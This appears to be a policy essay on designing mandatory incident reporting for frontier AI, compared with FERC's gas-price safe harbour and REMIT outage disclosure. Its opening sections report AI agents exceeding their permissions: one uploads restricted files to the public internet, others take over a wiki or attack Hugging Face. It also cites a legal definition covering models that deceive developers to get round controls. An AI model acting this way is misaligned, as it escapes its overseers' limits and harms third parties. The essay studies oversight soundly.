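# Mandatory incident reporting for frontier AI: aggregation, anonymity, deadlines and safe harbours

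## What a reporting rule must decide, and why the data are sensitive

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong with a product or facility. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants have had this duty for decades. The authority uses the reports to spot dangers that no single company can see, to decide whether to step in, and sometimes to punish. Lawmakers have now extended the duty to the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) reports similar laws in Illinois and New York.

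An incident from April 2026 shows what such a report might contain. OpenAI had asked a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools, largely on their own) to complete a workbook together, using only local files. The agents had trouble passing files to one another, so one of them uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. OpenAI published this episode and five others that September, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

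A safety regulator would also want to know what the files contained, which control should have blocked the upload, and whether the same gap exists in models that customers use today. It would ask how long the files stayed online, who opened them, and when staff first noticed. A company has a reason to withhold each of these facts.

OpenAI chose whether to publish and what to include. CNA, in *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, reports the company's caveat that the six accounts do not show how often such behaviour occurs. CNA also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known of another episode, in which agents took over a dormant German wiki, and had decided not to disclose it. A mandatory rule removes that choice for the events it covers. Healthcare's experience suggests why a legislature might want such a rule. CSET, a research centre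 at Georgetown University, found that the sector's use of voluntary reporting had resulted in missing incidents and data that analysts could not compare.

Reporting also differs from publishing. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "reporting" to mean only a formal, one-way message to an oversight body. Disclosure is when one party informs many, typically the public, and sharing is when peers exchange information with each other. OpenAI's six accounts were disclosures in this sense. A company may well give an authority information that it would never disclose to the public.

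### Which events count

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, or in which the system's behaviour or a breach of the system meets the reporting rule's definition. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. Whether a rule covers near misses determines how much evidence the authority will see. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm.

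A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models above a threshold of capability or computing power that a law sets. California draws the line at 10^26 computing operations in training, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). What such a company must report is a "critical safety incident", the term in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, has four branches:

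- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, where death or injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

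Only the last branch can apply before anyone is hurt. The April upload, as OpenAI has described it, seems to fall outside all four. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face was much more serious, but it also fell outside all four, according to a state official quoted by Mission Local. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

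### What a company stands to lose

The most familiar worry is that reports could reveal trade secrets. To explain why an agent misbehaved, an engineer may have to describe the training data, the reward used to train the model or the company's internal tools, all of which would interest competitors. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share such details even when there was no incident.

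A report can also show an attacker what to do. In ordinary software, that danger shrinks once the company ships a fix. Wei and Heim observe that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself, which suggests that a report of a working exploit could stay dangerous for longer.

Incident data are also sensitive because they can be used in lawsuits. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which the attorney general's office called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had announced in July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face made the breach public, as Arnold and Llerena recount. Silence might not have protected OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach. But a plaintiff in such a case wants to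 know what staff knew and when, and a candid incident report would contain that information. The terms on which OpenAI let outside researchers examine the attack suggest a similar concern. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed, at the company's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked. Fear of lawsuits can also lead firms to write less down, a response on which Wei and Heim cite research. This damages safety work inside the company as well as outside it, because the company's own engineers lose the record too.

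A useful report on a misbehaving chatbot or agent may include personal data from its logs, such as what users typed and which files they supplied. Sidhu and colleagues warn that such logging creates a privacy risk, and that attackers may recover identities even after a company has replaced names with codes or pooled the data.

Finally, a report may move a share price. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company are publicly traded, and anyone who learns of a serious failure before it becomes public could profit by trading on it. For these companies, the order in which people learn of an incident matters, as well as who learns of it.

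These worries concern different readers: rivals, attackers, plaintiffs, strangers and traders. Delaying publication helps against attackers if the company can fix the weakness in the meantime, but it does little against a lawsuit. Keeping reports from the public also keeps them from rivals, but it does not stop a prosecutor with a subpoena.

### Protections that are easy to confuse

The body that receives a confidential report knows who filed it but does not make the name public, while an anonymous report hides the name even from that body. California's Office of Emergency Services takes confidential submissions from developers and the public through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Anonymity suits an employee who fears reprisal. It hardly suits a company with a legal duty to report, because the authority could not tell which companies had failed to file,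 and it could not ask follow-up questions.

De-identification means removing names and other revealing details from a report before passing it on. An authority that de-identifies a report knew the author at the start and could check the facts, so de-identified reports differ in practice from anonymous ones, although Wei and Heim place the two in a single category. Aggregation goes further and publishes totals or summaries in place of the reports. An aggregate might show only that there were nine failures of a given type, without the step-by-step account of a failure that a de-identified report can still give. In either case, someone may be able to work out from other information whom the record concerns, which is called re-identification.

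A safe harbour protects a company from penalties for a stated kind of conduct if the company meets stated conditions. A rule might waive fines for mistakes in a first report if the company filed on time and corrected them promptly. The company could still be sued over the harm itself. Immunity is broader and blocks a whole class of claims or penalties, often regardless of how carefully the company behaved. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, uses "limited enforcement immunity" for the protection that encourages voluntary reports in aviation.

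A use restriction limits what the recipient of information may do with it. For example, an agency may read a report but may not base a fine on it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes a private agreement that lets six large developers use what they learn from one another only for listed safety and security purposes. Legal privilege protects a document from disclosure in court, but it generally does not cover the underlying facts, so a lawyer who cannot obtain a memo about an incident may still question an engineer about what happened. Because a use restriction binds only the recipient, a report with no other protection could still be shown to a jury in a case brought by someone else.

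Two more terms concern mistakes. A rebuttable presumption is an assumption that the authority treats as true until evidence shows otherwise. If the law presumes that a company reported in good faith, the authority has to prove that the company did not. An amended report, which some laws call a supplemental report, corrects or completes an earlier one.

### Learning and accountability

Reporting systems serve two main purposes, learning and accountability. Learning means using past incidents to change products and procedures so as to prevent future harm. Accountability means penalizing those responsible for harm or ordering them to make corrections, and thereby deterring others.

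Learning and accountability place conflicting demands on a reporting rule, as the April upload shows. To learn from the upload, an authority would want to hear of it even though no one is known to have been harmed, and it would want the engineers to describe their own mistakes frankly. The surest way to get that account is to promise that nobody will be penalised for giving it, and to remove the company's name before other developers read it. To hold the company accountable, the authority needs its name, a record that will stand up in a dispute, and the power to fine, but it cannot use that power if it has promised not to penalise anyone.

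There is evidence for both designs. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Such stated intentions are weaker evidence than a count of reports before and after a change in the law. For the other design, Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that made companies report data breaches to attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of reporting deterred careless practice. The study also found that where the law exempted encrypted data, companies evaded it by not reporting breaches in which the thieves had taken the encryption key as well.

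Who receives the report matters almost as much as what the law promises. Wei and Heim find that regulators usually run mandatory reporting systems, while bodies without enforcement powers tend to run systems meant for learning, partly because those who report incidents trust such bodies more.

### Seven dimensions of design

Wei and Heim began with 22 safety-critical industries and kept nine with well-documented reporting systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The industries they left out included electricity and cars. They drew seven dimensions of a reporting system from the literature on the nine. Anyone designing a reporting system has to settle each dimension, either deliberately or by default.

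| Dimension | Options | In the case of the April upload |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Prevent a repeat, or penalise the lapse |
| Actors | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments file; a company, private body or government receives | OpenAI or one of its staff could file, with a regulator or a neutral body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety more than security, since no outsider attacked; rights too, if the files held personal data |
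| Level of risk | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm event | A near miss, unless the exposed files led to harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary, as things stood |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open, since OpenAI published under its own name |
| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A warning to other developers, or an investigation of this one |

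Wei and Heim find that a system can in theory serve both learning and accountability but rarely does in practice, because the two goals often call for opposite choices in the other rows. They suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems. The finding deserves some caution because they assigned each system they classified to one goal or the other, so their own tally could not have included a mixed one. They acknowledge that real systems may not divide so neatly. Their claim that mixed systems are rare rests on earlier work, including draft World Health Organization guidelines from 2005.

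Wei and Heim found little research on anonymity in systems that legally require companies to report incidents, though most such systems appear to be open or confidential. They also reviewed 30 articles and reports with proposals for AI incident reporting. Of these, 21 did not discuss the reporter's anonymity, and only three addressed all seven dimensions in the review.

### Four questions for every case

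The framework is broad, but most disputes over sensitive reports concern four narrower questions. The table has no separate rows for two of them, the ones about deadlines and errors.

1. Whom does the authority name, and to whom? A regulator will nearly always know which company filed. What varies is whether other agencies, rivals and the public find out, and how soon.

2. What does the authority aggregate? It can publish each report, a de-identified version, or only totals. Totals protect the reporter best where many companies contribute to them, and they tell an engineer the least.

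3. When is the report due? The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which presuppose a finished analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. Its members are the companies that would have to file, so they have an interest in longer deadlines, but the difficulty is real. Wei and Heim suggest that a phased duty may suit severe incidents, with a short early notice and details to follow. OpenAI's voluntary scheme allows six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It sets no fixed date for complex cases, which may well include the most serious.

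4. How does the authority treat errors? A report that staff write within days of an incident will probably get something wrong. If the authority punishes every mistake, companies will wait as long as the law allows and then say as little as they can. If it forgives every mistake, a company can file something vague or misleading and call it a first draft.

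## Energy prices: protection for honest reporting errors

Since 2003, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate wholesale trade in natural gas and electricity in the United States, has protected companies that make honest mistakes when they report their trades. If a company reports in a prescribed way, FERC presumes that it acted in good faith and does not punish it for inadvertent errors. FERC adopted the policy because companies had begun to report fewer trades, fearing that their mistakes would be treated as lies.

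### False reports and the fear that followed

A natural gas price index is a weighted average of the prices that buyers and sellers agreed at one location. Trade publishers such as Platts, Natural Gas Intelligence and Argus calculate it from fixed-price trades, in which the two parties negotiate a price. Companies report these trades voluntarily. Many other contracts use the index as their price. According to FERC's *Actions Regarding the Commission's Policy on Price Index Formation and Transparency* (2020), pipelines also use indices in their tariffs, state regulators use them to judge whether utilities bought gas prudently, and many financial contracts settle against them. A trader who holds such a contract can profit from moving the index, and a false report is an easy way to do so.

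Companies deliberately gave false information about gas trades to price indices during the Western energy crisis of 2000–2001. FERC's staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) concluded that manipulation of the indices had apparently caused part of the trouble in the gas market, and that gas prices had in turn driven electricity prices. It also blamed a supply shortage, flawed market design and inconsistent rules, without which the staff thought manipulation would have failed. In March 2003, FERC disclosed that five entities had admitted their traders gave false information about gas trades. By then the staff trusted the published indices so little that they advised FERC not to use them to calculate electricity refunds in California.

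In April 2003 FERC ordered a group of companies to show that they had disciplined the employees who took part and had a clear code of conduct for price reporting (FERC, 2003). Meanwhile, companies were reporting fewer trades, a "troubling decrease" that FERC's *Commission Issues Guidelines on Price Indices* (2003) attributes to fear of making mistakes. The decrease made the original problem worse, because a false report moves an average further when there are fewer honest ones. In June 2003 FERC's staff warned that better methods would not help if too few fixed-price trades remained to form a price (FERC, 2003).

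Yet neither FERC nor the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, had ever brought a false-reporting case over an inadvertent error. Their chairmen said so in the *Statement of CFTC/FERC Chairmen Regarding Energy Market False Reporting* (2003) and promised that neither agency would bring one. Companies had seen the agencies pursue deliberate lies and may have doubted that investigators could distinguish them from honest mistakes.

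### What a company does, and what it gets

FERC issued its policy statement on July 24, 2003. Reporting stayed voluntary, but a company that wanted protection had to meet five standards, which FERC (2022) restates:

1. **Code of conduct.** The company adopts and publishes a code that employees follow when they trade or report trades.
2. **Source of data.** A department that is independent of the traders sends in the reports.
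3. **Data reported.** The company reports each trade with an unaffiliated company, giving the price, the volume, the location, whether it bought or sold, and whether delivery is for the next day or the next month.
4. **Error resolution.** The company cooperates promptly with the publisher's process for resolving errors.
5. **Retention and review.** The company keeps its trade records for a minimum period, and an independent auditor reviews how it gathers and submits data.

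The standard on the source of data takes the job of reporting away from the people with the strongest motive to lie. The standard on data reported addresses the subtler abuse of selective reporting, in which a company could shift the index by choosing which trades to report, without entering a false number. FERC's *Natural Gas Policy Act* rule of 2003 required sellers under its market rules to keep the data for three years.

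In return, the company gets a rebuttable presumption that its reports are accurate, timely and in good faith. It need only show that it adopted and followed the standards, which helps most when a mistake happened to favour the company.

FERC also promised not to prosecute or penalise inadvertent errors, or refer them to other agencies (restated in FERC, 2005). The promise not to refer errors matters because a company would gain little if FERC declined to fine it but referred the error to another agency.

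FERC warned that it would prosecute companies that did not act in good faith, or refer them to other agencies, and that the safe harbour would not protect those who "manipulate, misinform, or mislead". A company can also lose the presumption without lying, for instance by letting its traders send in the data. The many sellers covered by FERC's market rules can choose not to report, but since November 2003 the rules have required those that do report to follow the standards.

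The publishers also have standards to meet. A publisher signs confidentiality agreements with the companies, checks purchases against sales, contacts companies about discrepancies and undergoes an independent audit every year. It publishes aggregated data for each location: the total volume, the number of trades, the highest and lowest prices and the weighted average. It also gives FERC access to the data for investigations. FERC's *Order Regarding Future Monitoring of Voluntary Price Formation* (November 2004) found that ten publishers fully or substantially met the standards.

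### One mistyped trade

Suppose that ten trades of equal size take place at one location, all at $3.15 per million British thermal units, the usual unit for gas. One seller's clerk types $3.51, so the index comes out at about $3.19 instead of $3.15. If the clerk had typed $31.50, the index would have been nearly $6, and somebody would have noticed at once. The smaller error is harder to notice, but it still changes what every buyer on an index contract pays.

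The publisher finds the slip when it compares the seller's report with the buyer's, which gives the price as $3.15. It contacts the companies, and the seller's reporting staff check their record and send a correction. If the publisher has already released the index and the error is significant, it publishes a notice with the corrected price.

FERC might then ask the seller what happened. The seller produces its code of conduct, shows that its traders had no part in the report, and hands over the original record and the correction. FERC presumes good faith, so the seller faces no penalty or referral unless contrary evidence turns up.

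This check depends on the buyer also reporting the trade, which is voluntary. If the buyer doesn't report it, the publisher has no purchase to match with the sale, and the error may go unnoticed until an audit, long after the contracts have settled at the wrong price. The system therefore gets worse at finding errors as fewer companies report.

If one of the seller's traders held a contract that pays more when the index rises and told the clerk to type $3.51, the report would look the same as one containing an honest mistake. A message from the trader to the clerk would rebut the presumption, and FERC could prosecute. A company can also lose the presumption through carelessness. If the clerk makes the same slip every week and the company ignores the publisher's queries, it has broken the standard on error resolution and can no longer claim the presumption, even though nobody meant to deceive.

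### A hub to check and pool the trades

In 2005 FERC had to decide how far its protection for honest reporting errors extended. An industry group, the Committee of Chief Risk Officers, was working with about 30 companies on a prototype Energy Data Hub. According to FERC's order of July 6, an independent operator would collect trades from all kinds of market participants, authenticate them and notify companies of errors. It would then anonymize the data, remove double counting as far as possible, and pool the trades in a database. Buyers, sellers, regulators, rating agencies and index publishers could use the aggregate data.

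The committee worried that companies would avoid the hub while they were unsure whether the safe harbour covered it. FERC gave the committee most of the assurances it wanted. A company that sends its trades to a hub gets the same protection as one that sends them to a publisher, if it follows the five standards. The hub has its own protection for inadvertent errors in the aggregate data it passes on, once it has adopted the standards for handling data and safeguards against spreading wrong or misleading prices. Companies keep their protection while the hub is being tested, when a new system is likely to make the most mistakes.

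FERC refused only the committee's request that it not target the hub when investigating participants' trades. It said it did not intend to target the hub, but that any such body might receive requests for data in a targeted investigation of possible false reporting or manipulation, or in another inquiry within FERC's legal powers. It explained that existing publishers were already subject to such requests and that it did not want to favour one structure over another. Agreeing to the request would also have had a practical drawback that FERC did not mention. Investigators could still have asked each company for its own records, but would have lost access to a place that held both sides of a trade.

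Removing names would thus have protected a company from competitors who used the hub, but not from FERC. Platts, which already published indices, still objected that the request was premature because the hub had not met all the standards that publishers had to meet. FERC replied that it was not endorsing the hub, and that the hub could ask for a review once it began to operate.

Pooling prices hides a company only where enough other companies trade. The Houston Ship Channel in Texas had nearly 100 deals a day in 2008 but averaged six in 2021, and on some days it had none, according to FERC. On a day with a single deal, the average is the price of that deal. To approve a daily index for a gas tariff, FERC requires an average of at least five trades, five trading parties or 25,000 million British thermal units a day. These minimums are meant to make the price reliable, and they do little to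 hide an individual company, since one large trade a day could meet the volume minimum.

### The attempt to put the promise into regulation

The safe harbour rests on a policy statement, which describes how FERC intends to use its discretion but does not bind the agency. In December 2020 FERC proposed to put the safe harbour into its regulations, and the Federal Register published the proposal the following March as *Safe Harbor Policy for Data Providers to Price Index Developers* (2021). It would have established the presumption and stated that inadvertent errors by companies that followed the standards were not violations. Only intentional or reckless behaviour could then have led to liability.

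FERC said that it had never taken enforcement action over an inadvertent error, but companies were still worried. The American Gas Association, a trade group, described a perception that a "fat finger" error could lead to an investigation. Argus, in comments that FERC quotes, said that even inadvertent errors could bring costly and disruptive investigations and audits. FERC promised in 2003 not to investigate honest mistakes, but it may have to look into a mistake to find out whether it was honest. Putting the promise into regulation would not have removed that difficulty.

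Eight of the nine comments on the proposal supported it, all from energy companies, their associations or Argus, a publisher that needs the data. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that there was no evidence the regulation would meaningfully improve reporting.

In April 2022 FERC revised the policy statement but did not act on the proposal, saying only that the safe harbour remained in effect. Commissioner James Danly agreed with the revision but complained that his colleagues gave no reason for not acting. The revision made reporting less work by letting companies report either their next-day or their next-month trades, rather than both, and audit themselves every two years instead of every year.

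FERC withdrew the proposal in November 2025, concluding that it did not need to change its regulations to promote reporting. Its notice, *Safe Harbor Policy for Data Providers to Price Index Developers* (2025), points out that 23 companies had begun reporting to publishers in 2023, and that some of them used the new option to report only monthly trades. It also notes that some publishers had added many trades from the Intercontinental Exchange, a trading platform, and that four publishers had won renewed approval. Argus' *FERC terminates 'safe harbor' rulemaking* (2025) reports that the vote was unanimous, and quotes FERC's statement that for over two decades it had "neither investigated nor imposed penalties on any company for inadvertent reporting errors". FERC added that it remained committed to the policy.

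That record shows that FERC kept its promise, but not how many errors companies made or whether FERC would have noticed a dishonest report that looked like a mistake. The policy statement still does not bind FERC, so a later commission could depart from it.

### Did the safe harbour bring in more reports?

FERC says that reporting rose after 2003 and that confidence in the indices grew. The safe harbour probably helped, but in the same years publishers adopted stricter checks and FERC set rules for the sellers that chose to report. FERC also warned that it might make reporting mandatory if confidence did not recover, which gave the industry another reason to cooperate.

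The most direct evidence that the safe harbour mattered to at least some companies comes from one company, National Fuel Gas Distribution Corporation. It wanted to report but stopped only because it was unsure whether the safe harbour applied to a company outside FERC's market rules. It asked FERC, which confirmed in the 2005 order that it did.

The safe harbour was not enough to keep reporting high. FERC tracks the market through Form 552, an annual return from companies that buy or sell more than 2.2 trillion British thermal units of gas a year. FERC estimates that the volume of fixed-price trades companies reported to publishers fell by about 54% between 2010 and 2019, and by about 58% between 2010 and 2020. The safe harbour stayed the same throughout. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of gas that companies traded at an index price rose from 68% to 82%. Companies therefore probably had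 fewer fixed-price trades to report, so part of the fall may have had nothing to do with fear.

The Form 552 figures are rough, partly because a parent company may file aggregate totals for all its affiliates, even if only some of them report to publishers. This makes filing easier for companies, but it leaves FERC unsure how much trading is reported to publishers, which is what it wants to track. Its staff therefore calculate the lowest and highest volumes that the totals allow and average the two. The figures also leave out the trades that publishers obtain from the Intercontinental Exchange.

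The safe harbour was unchanged when the new reporters arrived in 2023, but the workload had changed, and FERC's estimates suggest that the difference was large for some companies. A company that dropped its next-day reports would save four hours on each of 249 trading days, or nearly 1,000 hours a year. Auditing every two years would save another 40 hours a year on average. FERC made these estimates for companies that already reported, but a company deciding whether to start would face a similar workload. The 23 new reporters are a substantial number beside the roughly 125 reporting companies that FERC counted in 2022, but this figure does not show how many others stopped reporting or how much gas the new reporters traded.

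On this evidence, the newcomers are more likely to have joined because reporting became less work than because they became less afraid of it. Public Citizen's doubt about the regulation looks reasonable, since companies joined without it. The record doesn't show whether they would have joined with no safe harbour at all, because the safe harbour has been in place since 2003.

### How far the comparison goes

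FERC had to encourage companies to report prices, because a nervous company could stop reporting. A frontier developer with a legal duty to report cannot lawfully stop, but it can still delay, say little, or decide that an event does not meet the definition of an incident. A safe harbour in a mandatory system would therefore have to be judged by whether reports became earlier and franker, and FERC's figures on volumes and numbers of companies do not measure either.

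Trades are also much easier to check than incidents. A trade has a price, a volume and a place, and the buyer and seller both have a record of it. An account of why an AI agent got round a control depends on judgement, and often only the developer has the logs. Nobody can match it with a second report the way a publisher matches a sale with a purchase. Averaging also suits prices better than incidents, because traders want to know the average price.

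The most important difference is that an AI incident report may describe conduct that was itself unlawful or negligent. A company that reports a gas sale has normally done nothing wrong by making the sale, so only mistakes in the report need forgiving. FERC's safe harbour has never covered misconduct in the trading itself, and a similar clause for AI developers need not cover the incident.

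## Power plant outages and electricity bids: named at once, or unnamed and later

Gas traders can use an average price without names, but electricity traders also need to know which plant has broken down. European and British law therefore requires power plant owners to announce significant outages publicly, normally within an hour. In the United States, most market operators wait months to publish the prices at which plants offer their power, and they replace each name with a code.

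### Why outages carry names and bids do not

In a typical wholesale electricity market, power plant owners offer power from each generating unit at stated prices. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers until they meet demand, and the last offer accepted sets the price. If that price is $40 per megawatt-hour and a cheap 500 MW unit breaks down, the operator has to accept more expensive offers, and the price may rise to $90. A trader who learns of the breakdown first can buy power for later delivery at close to $40 from someone who doesn't know about it. Prompt publication removes that advantage. The notice needs to name the plant because the effect on prices depends on where the plant is, what fuel it burns and how long the repair will take. If the notice left the name out, traders who could guess the plant would still have an advantage.

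Offers reveal a company's strategy. Two large sellers might both earn more if each priced some of its capacity at $90, but either could win sales by undercutting the other. If each sees the other's offers within the hour, it can check whether its rival has matched its price and retaliate if not, without the two ever speaking. Economists call this tacit coordination, and *Your bids are showing* (Ravi, 2026) describes the risk. Publishing offers later slows retaliation, and removing the sellers' names hides who undercut whom. *Comparing auction designs where suppliers have uncertain costs and uncertain pivotal status* (Holmberg and Wolak, 2018) identifies circumstances in which more transparency makes a market more competitive, so prompt publication need not always harm buyers.

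### What an owner must publish

The European Union adopted its Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT) in 2011, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 4 of both versions requires energy companies to publish inside information about the facilities they own, control or operate, "in an effective and timely manner".

Inside information is precise, not yet public, related to a wholesale energy product, and likely to affect prices significantly if it came out. ACER, the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators, recommends that a company first check whether its information is of a kind the regulation lists, such as the planned or unplanned unavailability of a plant, and then whether it meets all four conditions. A maintenance shutdown can therefore qualify as well as a breakdown.

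The company publishes an "urgent market message". E-Control's *Disclosure of inside information*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, lists what ACER expects in it: when the event happened, the plant's name and location, the capacity lost and the capacity left, the fuel, the cause, and when the plant should return. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* amended REMIT to require publication through an authorised platform that everyone can access for free. The platform must show the company's name and, where applicable, the code of the affected unit. A notice on the company's own website can now only supplement the one on the platform. These amendments do not apply in Britain, where Article 4 of REMIT prescribes no platform.

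Although Article 4 sets no deadline in hours, ACER expects a company to publish its message as soon as possible and within an hour at the latest, unless another rule sets a different limit, and always before the company trades on the information. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013) also gives grid operators an hour to publish large outages on the transmission network.

### A first message that may be wrong

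Within an hour, a power plant's owner can tell that a unit has stopped, but often not why. Suppose a 500 MW gas unit fails at 2 p.m. At 2.30 its owner publishes the time, the unit and the lost capacity, gives the cause as unknown, and estimates that the unit will be back by morning. That evening engineers find a damaged turbine blade, which will take three weeks to replace. The owner publishes a second version with the cause and the new return date. Both versions carry the same thread number. The owner leaves the first unchanged, a principle that ACER (2026) restated in March, so anyone can later see what the owner told the market and when.

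The owner in this example has done nothing wrong. ACER accepts that forecasts are uncertain, so a company meets its duty if it used all the available data, made a reasonable effort and published an update when the forecast changed. ACER expects regular updates while the cause is unknown.

ACER is stricter about facts. If the owner had typed 50 MW instead of 500, ACER would regard the incorrect message as a breach of Article 4, according to E-Control. The guidance has no presumption of good faith like the one FERC gives companies that report gas prices, but it does excuse a company that sent its message on time to a platform with a temporary fault. EU platforms may catch some mistakes sooner under the 2024 amendments, which require them to be able to check messages for omissions and obvious errors and ask for a corrected version.

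An AI developer's first account of an incident would contain the same mixture of facts and forecasts. The time an agent gained access to a server is logged, but for weeks the developer may have only a guess at how many people were affected. A regulator could excuse a wrong guess without excusing a misreported access time.

### When the public may wait but the regulator may not

Article 4(2) lets a company exceptionally delay publication to protect its legitimate interests, provided that the delay is unlikely to mislead the public and the company can keep the information confidential and does not base trading decisions on it. The company does not need permission, but it must send the regulator the information and its reasons for the delay without delay. Under the British text, *Obligation to publish inside information*, the company sends these only to the national regulator, while in the EU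 it sends them to both ACER and the national regulator, as E-Control explains.

Under this arrangement, a company gets more time to tell the public but not to tell the regulator. It must also commit to a reason for the delay while the facts are fresh, which makes it harder to invent one later. A developer still repairing a weakness in an AI model would have a similar case for delaying public disclosure.

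A company may also delay publishing sensitive information about the protection of critical infrastructure if the state has classified it. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* gives grid operators a narrower option. They may leave out the name and location of a sensitive transmission asset, but they must still publish the effect on capacity, the reason and the dates. This de-identifies a single report but keeps the information traders need most.

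### Four trading days at Fiddler's Ferry

SSE, a British power company, received the first fine in Britain or the EU over the publication of inside information. It had announced that three units at its Fiddler's Ferry power station were likely to close on April 1, 2016. On March 22, according to Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, SSE signed a non-binding agreement with National Grid for one of the units to provide "black start" capability, the ability to restart the grid after a total shutdown. The same day it decided to keep its right to feed power into the grid from all three units, which together could meet 3% of Britain's peak demand. SSE announced the change on March 30, once it had finalised the contract.

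For four trading days, other companies expected tighter supply than was likely, and some probably paid too much for power. SSE had considered on March 22 whether it held inside information and wrongly concluded that it did not. Ofgem found no evidence of bad faith but fined the company.

Ofgem's *Finding that SSE Generation Limited has breached Article 4* (August 2020) set the penalty at £2,627,000, then reduced it to £2,060,000 because SSE admitted the breach and settled early. Ofgem describes the reduction as 30%, but it is about 22% of the full penalty, so the discount presumably applied to only part of it. Ofgem also took into account that the duty was fairly new and guidance was limited, and warned that later failures would probably bring larger penalties.

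SSE had waited for a binding contract before disclosing, but Ofgem held that the non-binding one already mattered because it made closure unlikely. In 2024 the EU added a similar principle to its version of REMIT, which now states that an intermediate step in a long process can itself be inside information. SSE could hardly have relied on Article 4(2), since it had left its own earlier announcement uncorrected.

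The case gives companies a reason to publish when in doubt. But one fine in the nine years after the EU adopted REMIT is a weak deterrent, and Ofgem took more than four years to impose it.

### The 100 MW habit

Some plant owners avoid judging each outage by publishing only when a unit loses at least 100 MW. Ofgem objected to this practice in an April 2026 open letter, *Publication of inside information under REMIT Article 4*. Some companies had called 100 MW an official threshold, although REMIT has none, and as a result some units of up to 99 MW had no means of publishing their outages. The companies may have taken the figure from *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013*, which uses 100 MW as the trigger for transmission outages.

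Ofgem considers any fixed number unreliable because the effect of an outage depends on the state of the market. When supply is tight, losing 80 MW might matter more than losing 150 MW on a mild night. Small outages can also add up. Ofgem recorded several occasions when unpublished outages at different units overlapped, with a combined loss of hundreds of megawatts. This risk has grown as small units have taken a larger role in supplying power.

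Suppose five 80 MW units fail on one cold evening, so the market loses 400 MW, and nobody publishes anything. If one company owns all five, it knows the total and could trade on it, a risk that Ofgem thinks some companies overlook. If each unit has a different owner, none of them knows the total. More careful judgement by each owner would not fully solve that problem, but a lower threshold or a body that collected the small outages would help. Ofgem prescribes no method and accepts internal thresholds as long as companies treat them as advisory.

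The EU may take a different approach, as its 2024 amendments allow the European Commission to set minimum thresholds for events likely to affect prices. A numerical threshold in law would spare companies the kind of judgement that SSE got wrong, but it could make permanent the gap that worries Ofgem. An AI incident law with a high threshold of harm could have the same gap if several developers each saw a minor version of the same failure.

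### Offers that appear months later, under a code

American market operators publish offers partly so that outsiders can check how well the auctions work. After a committee recommended publication in July 1999, CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, argued that the data would help buyers make better decisions and push sellers to compete. It also expected publication to help smaller companies, because large ones could already afford to collect and analyse market data themselves.

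*Does Release of Electric Market Offer Data Facilitate Collusion or Discourage It?* (Giberson, 2007) reported that most of these markets released offers after six months with the names masked. The most discussed objection to releasing them sooner was the risk of collusion. In 2008, FERC's Order 719 made three months the standard delay and required operators to mask identities, though they could ask for a different period. The delay and masking give outsiders evidence about the market without giving competitors recent information about one another.

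Operators still differ in when they publish bids and whether they name the bidders. PJM, which runs a large market in the eastern United States, publishes bids after four months, under codes that change every year. ISO-NE, the New England operator, gives each company and plant a consistent code, according to its *Real-Time Energy Offer Data*. ERCOT, the Texas operator, publishes names after 60 days. These delays apply only to the public. FERC's *Enhancement of Electricity Market Surveillance and Analysis through Ongoing Electronic Delivery* (2012) requires the operators it regulates to send it market data continuously.

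### Alberta removed the names but not the speed

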